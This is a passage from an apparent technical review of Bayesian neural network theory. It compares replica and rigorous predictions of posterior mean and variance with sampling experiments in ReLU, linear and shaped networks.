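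The 2026 experiments added ReLU units and up to ten hidden layers, mostly with 200 units per layer and up to 500 data points. For ReLU networks, the theory explained about 98% of the deviation from the infinite-width training error and 97% of the deviation from the infinite-width test error, in a mean-square sense. With one hidden layer, theory and experiment still agreed very well at n = 2.5p. But on random Gaussian inputs, the theory began to fail at that ratio in ReLU networks with more than three hidden layers.

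On CIFAR-10 with n = 2.5p and six or more layers, the sampler stayed on a plateau, sometimes for millions of updates, before dropping to a much lower error. The theory matched the plateau but not the final state. Four different samplers gave the same result, and the drop became sharper in larger networks, so it does not look like a small-network effect. A chain that appears to have converged can therefore agree with a theory that is wrong about the posterior.

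Another experiment measured the mean and variance separately in four-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 data points. It compared the usual prior with one whose readout variance was p times smaller, and also lowered the noise variance by a factor of p. The smaller-variance prior greatly reduced the total error, almost entirely by reducing the variance, and the theory captured the behaviour of both versions.

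The hidden weights had adapted to the data in that experiment. With 4,000 units per layer, the last layer's activations were clearly grouped by class, but a rescaled kernel with no class structure still predicted the outputs well. In linear networks, such a rescaling is known to correspond to adding a component proportional to yyᵀ to the hidden layers' kernels. Fisher and Marzouk's kernel that maximizes the marginal likelihood has the same direction.

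### Random and learned features in linear networks

*Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) compares Bayesian inference over all of a network's weights with inference over the readout alone. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is linear with mean square 1, and n, d and p grow together while γ² goes to zero. The paper derives the errors with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and the results agree well with numerical calculations at d = 100.

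Their formulas give the error of a posterior sample, which we can split into the squared error of the mean and the variance. Let v be the prior variance of the output, and take one hidden layer, noiseless labels and n < d:

- **Random features, p > n.** The squared error of the mean is (1 − n/d)/(1 − n/p), and the variance is v(1 − n/d)(1 − n/p).
- **Learned features, any p.** The squared error of the mean is 1 − n/d, and the variance is q*v(1 − n/d), where q* solves the equation above with r = 1/v.

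With random features and p below n, the data determine every readout weight, so the variance is zero. The following values are for n = d/2 and v = 4, a prior variance four times too large:

| Hidden units p | Random: squared error | Random: variance | Learned: squared error | Learned: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 1.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1.1n | 5.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 2n | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
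| 10n | 0.56 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With random features, the variance is far too small near p = n and too large in wide networks, as in the ReLU simulation of Baek and colleagues. Learning the hidden weights removes the peak in the error. With learned weights, the variance also becomes more accurate as the network narrows, because q* moves towards the value that corrects the prior. If v = 1, the learned network's variance equals its error at every width.

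At p = 10n, the error of a posterior sample is 2.36 for random features and 2.35 for learned ones. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that the two agree to first order in n/p, so training the hidden weights of a wide network improves this error only slightly. The total errors agree at this order even though only random features raise the error of the posterior mean.

The best width also differs between the two models. If p is above n and v = 4, random features have their lowest total, 2.0, at p = 2n, while learned features keep improving as the network narrows. Below p = n, the total for random features falls from its peak towards 1.0, the error of always predicting zero. The total for learned features also approaches 1.0 as p shrinks relative to n, but half of that is variance, and the squared error of their mean stays at 0.50. If the prior variance is too small and p is above n, wider networks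 do better for both models. With label noise, the error of either model diverges as n approaches d, except that random features with p < d reach their peak earlier, at n = p.

When n, d and p grow at fixed ratios with n < d, the only one of these variances that goes to zero is the random-feature variance with p < n, and that vanishing variance is wrong. The result for a linear network that learns its hidden weights is thus consistent with the failure to contract that Fisher and Marzouk observed.

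### Deep networks with weakened nonlinearity

*Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) is more mathematically rigorous but does not use a plain ReLU. Its networks have L hidden layers of p units, and each activation is close to the identity, with a small bend that weakens as the network grows. Without this "shaping", the nonlinearity would build up over many layers until the outputs lost all information about the inputs.

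They describe the evolution of the kernel from layer to layer as a random process in continuous time and prove that the network's marginal likelihood converges to the one computed from this process. The relevant quantity is τ = Ln/p, which acts as an effective depth. To first order in τ, with γ² at zero, the predictive mean is that of a fixed kernel, and the variance is multiplied by

1 + τ(r − 1)

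where r now uses the kernel of the raw inputs. Expanding q* for small n/p gives the same correction with L = 1, so the rigorous calculation agrees in form with the heuristic one where the two meet.

Its assumptions are restrictive, since there must be fewer data points than input dimensions and the kernel matrix of the inputs must stay well conditioned. The proof first sends the width and depth to infinity for fixed n and only then lets n grow. Hanin and Jiang expect the order of these limits not to matter but do not prove it. Their main results also leave out terms of order τ², so they do not cover large τ.

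*Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) had earlier treated a weak cubic activation at a physicist's level of rigour. At first order, the result is a kernel that reweights each input according to its overlap with the covariance of the data, which can change the mean as well as the variance. This is compatible with Hanin and Jiang's result because they make the nonlinearity itself proportional to τ, so the interaction would appear only at order τ².

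Hanin and Jiang also study how depth affects the marginal likelihood for leaky ReLU activations and nearly orthogonal inputs. When the inputs have unit scale and the outputs have mean square 1, extra depth lowers the marginal likelihood if the outputs sum to zero and raises it if they mostly share one sign.

### Enough data to recover the hidden weights

When n is proportional to p, the n observations carry little information about each of the pd hidden weights. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, study larger data sets, with p proportional to d and n proportional to d², so that n is proportional to the number of hidden weights. The labels come from a "teacher" network of the same architecture, and the Bayesian model uses the teacher's true prior and noise distribution. The p readout weights are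 so few compared with the hidden weights that treating them as known does not change the leading-order results.

With relatively little data, the posterior learns combinations of the teacher's hidden weights but does not align individual units with the teacher's units. The error in this phase does not depend on whether the hidden weights are Gaussian or binary. Above a critical value of n/d², units begin to match particular teacher units. Units with the largest readout weights match first as n grows, because they affect the outputs most. If all the readout weights are equal, nearly all the units match at a single transition.

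For Gaussian hidden weights, the transition occurs only if the activation has terms beyond the quadratic, as the ReLU does. With a purely quadratic activation and equal readout weights, for example, rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves the network's function unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the individual units.

A rescaled kernel cannot describe a posterior that recovers individual teacher units. El Harzli and Cuenca Grau also say that the rescaling breaks down when n grows in proportion to pd, and they propose a different estimate of the mean and variance. They compared this estimate with variational inference, which does not show that it agrees with the exact posterior.

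Barbier and colleagues calculate the prediction error but not the variance. In their setting, the true function and a posterior sample have the same distribution given the data, so the average variance of f(x) equals the average squared error of its mean. The better fit after the transition therefore comes with a smaller average variance.

These formulas come from an approximate replica calculation and assume a correct prior. Simulations with binary and Gaussian hidden weights matched the theory before the transition. After it, the better solution was much harder to reach. With binary weights, Metropolis–Hastings sampling got stuck in a worse state. With Gaussian weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and ordinary gradient training sometimes found the better solution, but for some targets the time they needed grew exponentially with d. A chain that fails to reach the better solution would give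 the mean and variance of the wrong phase.
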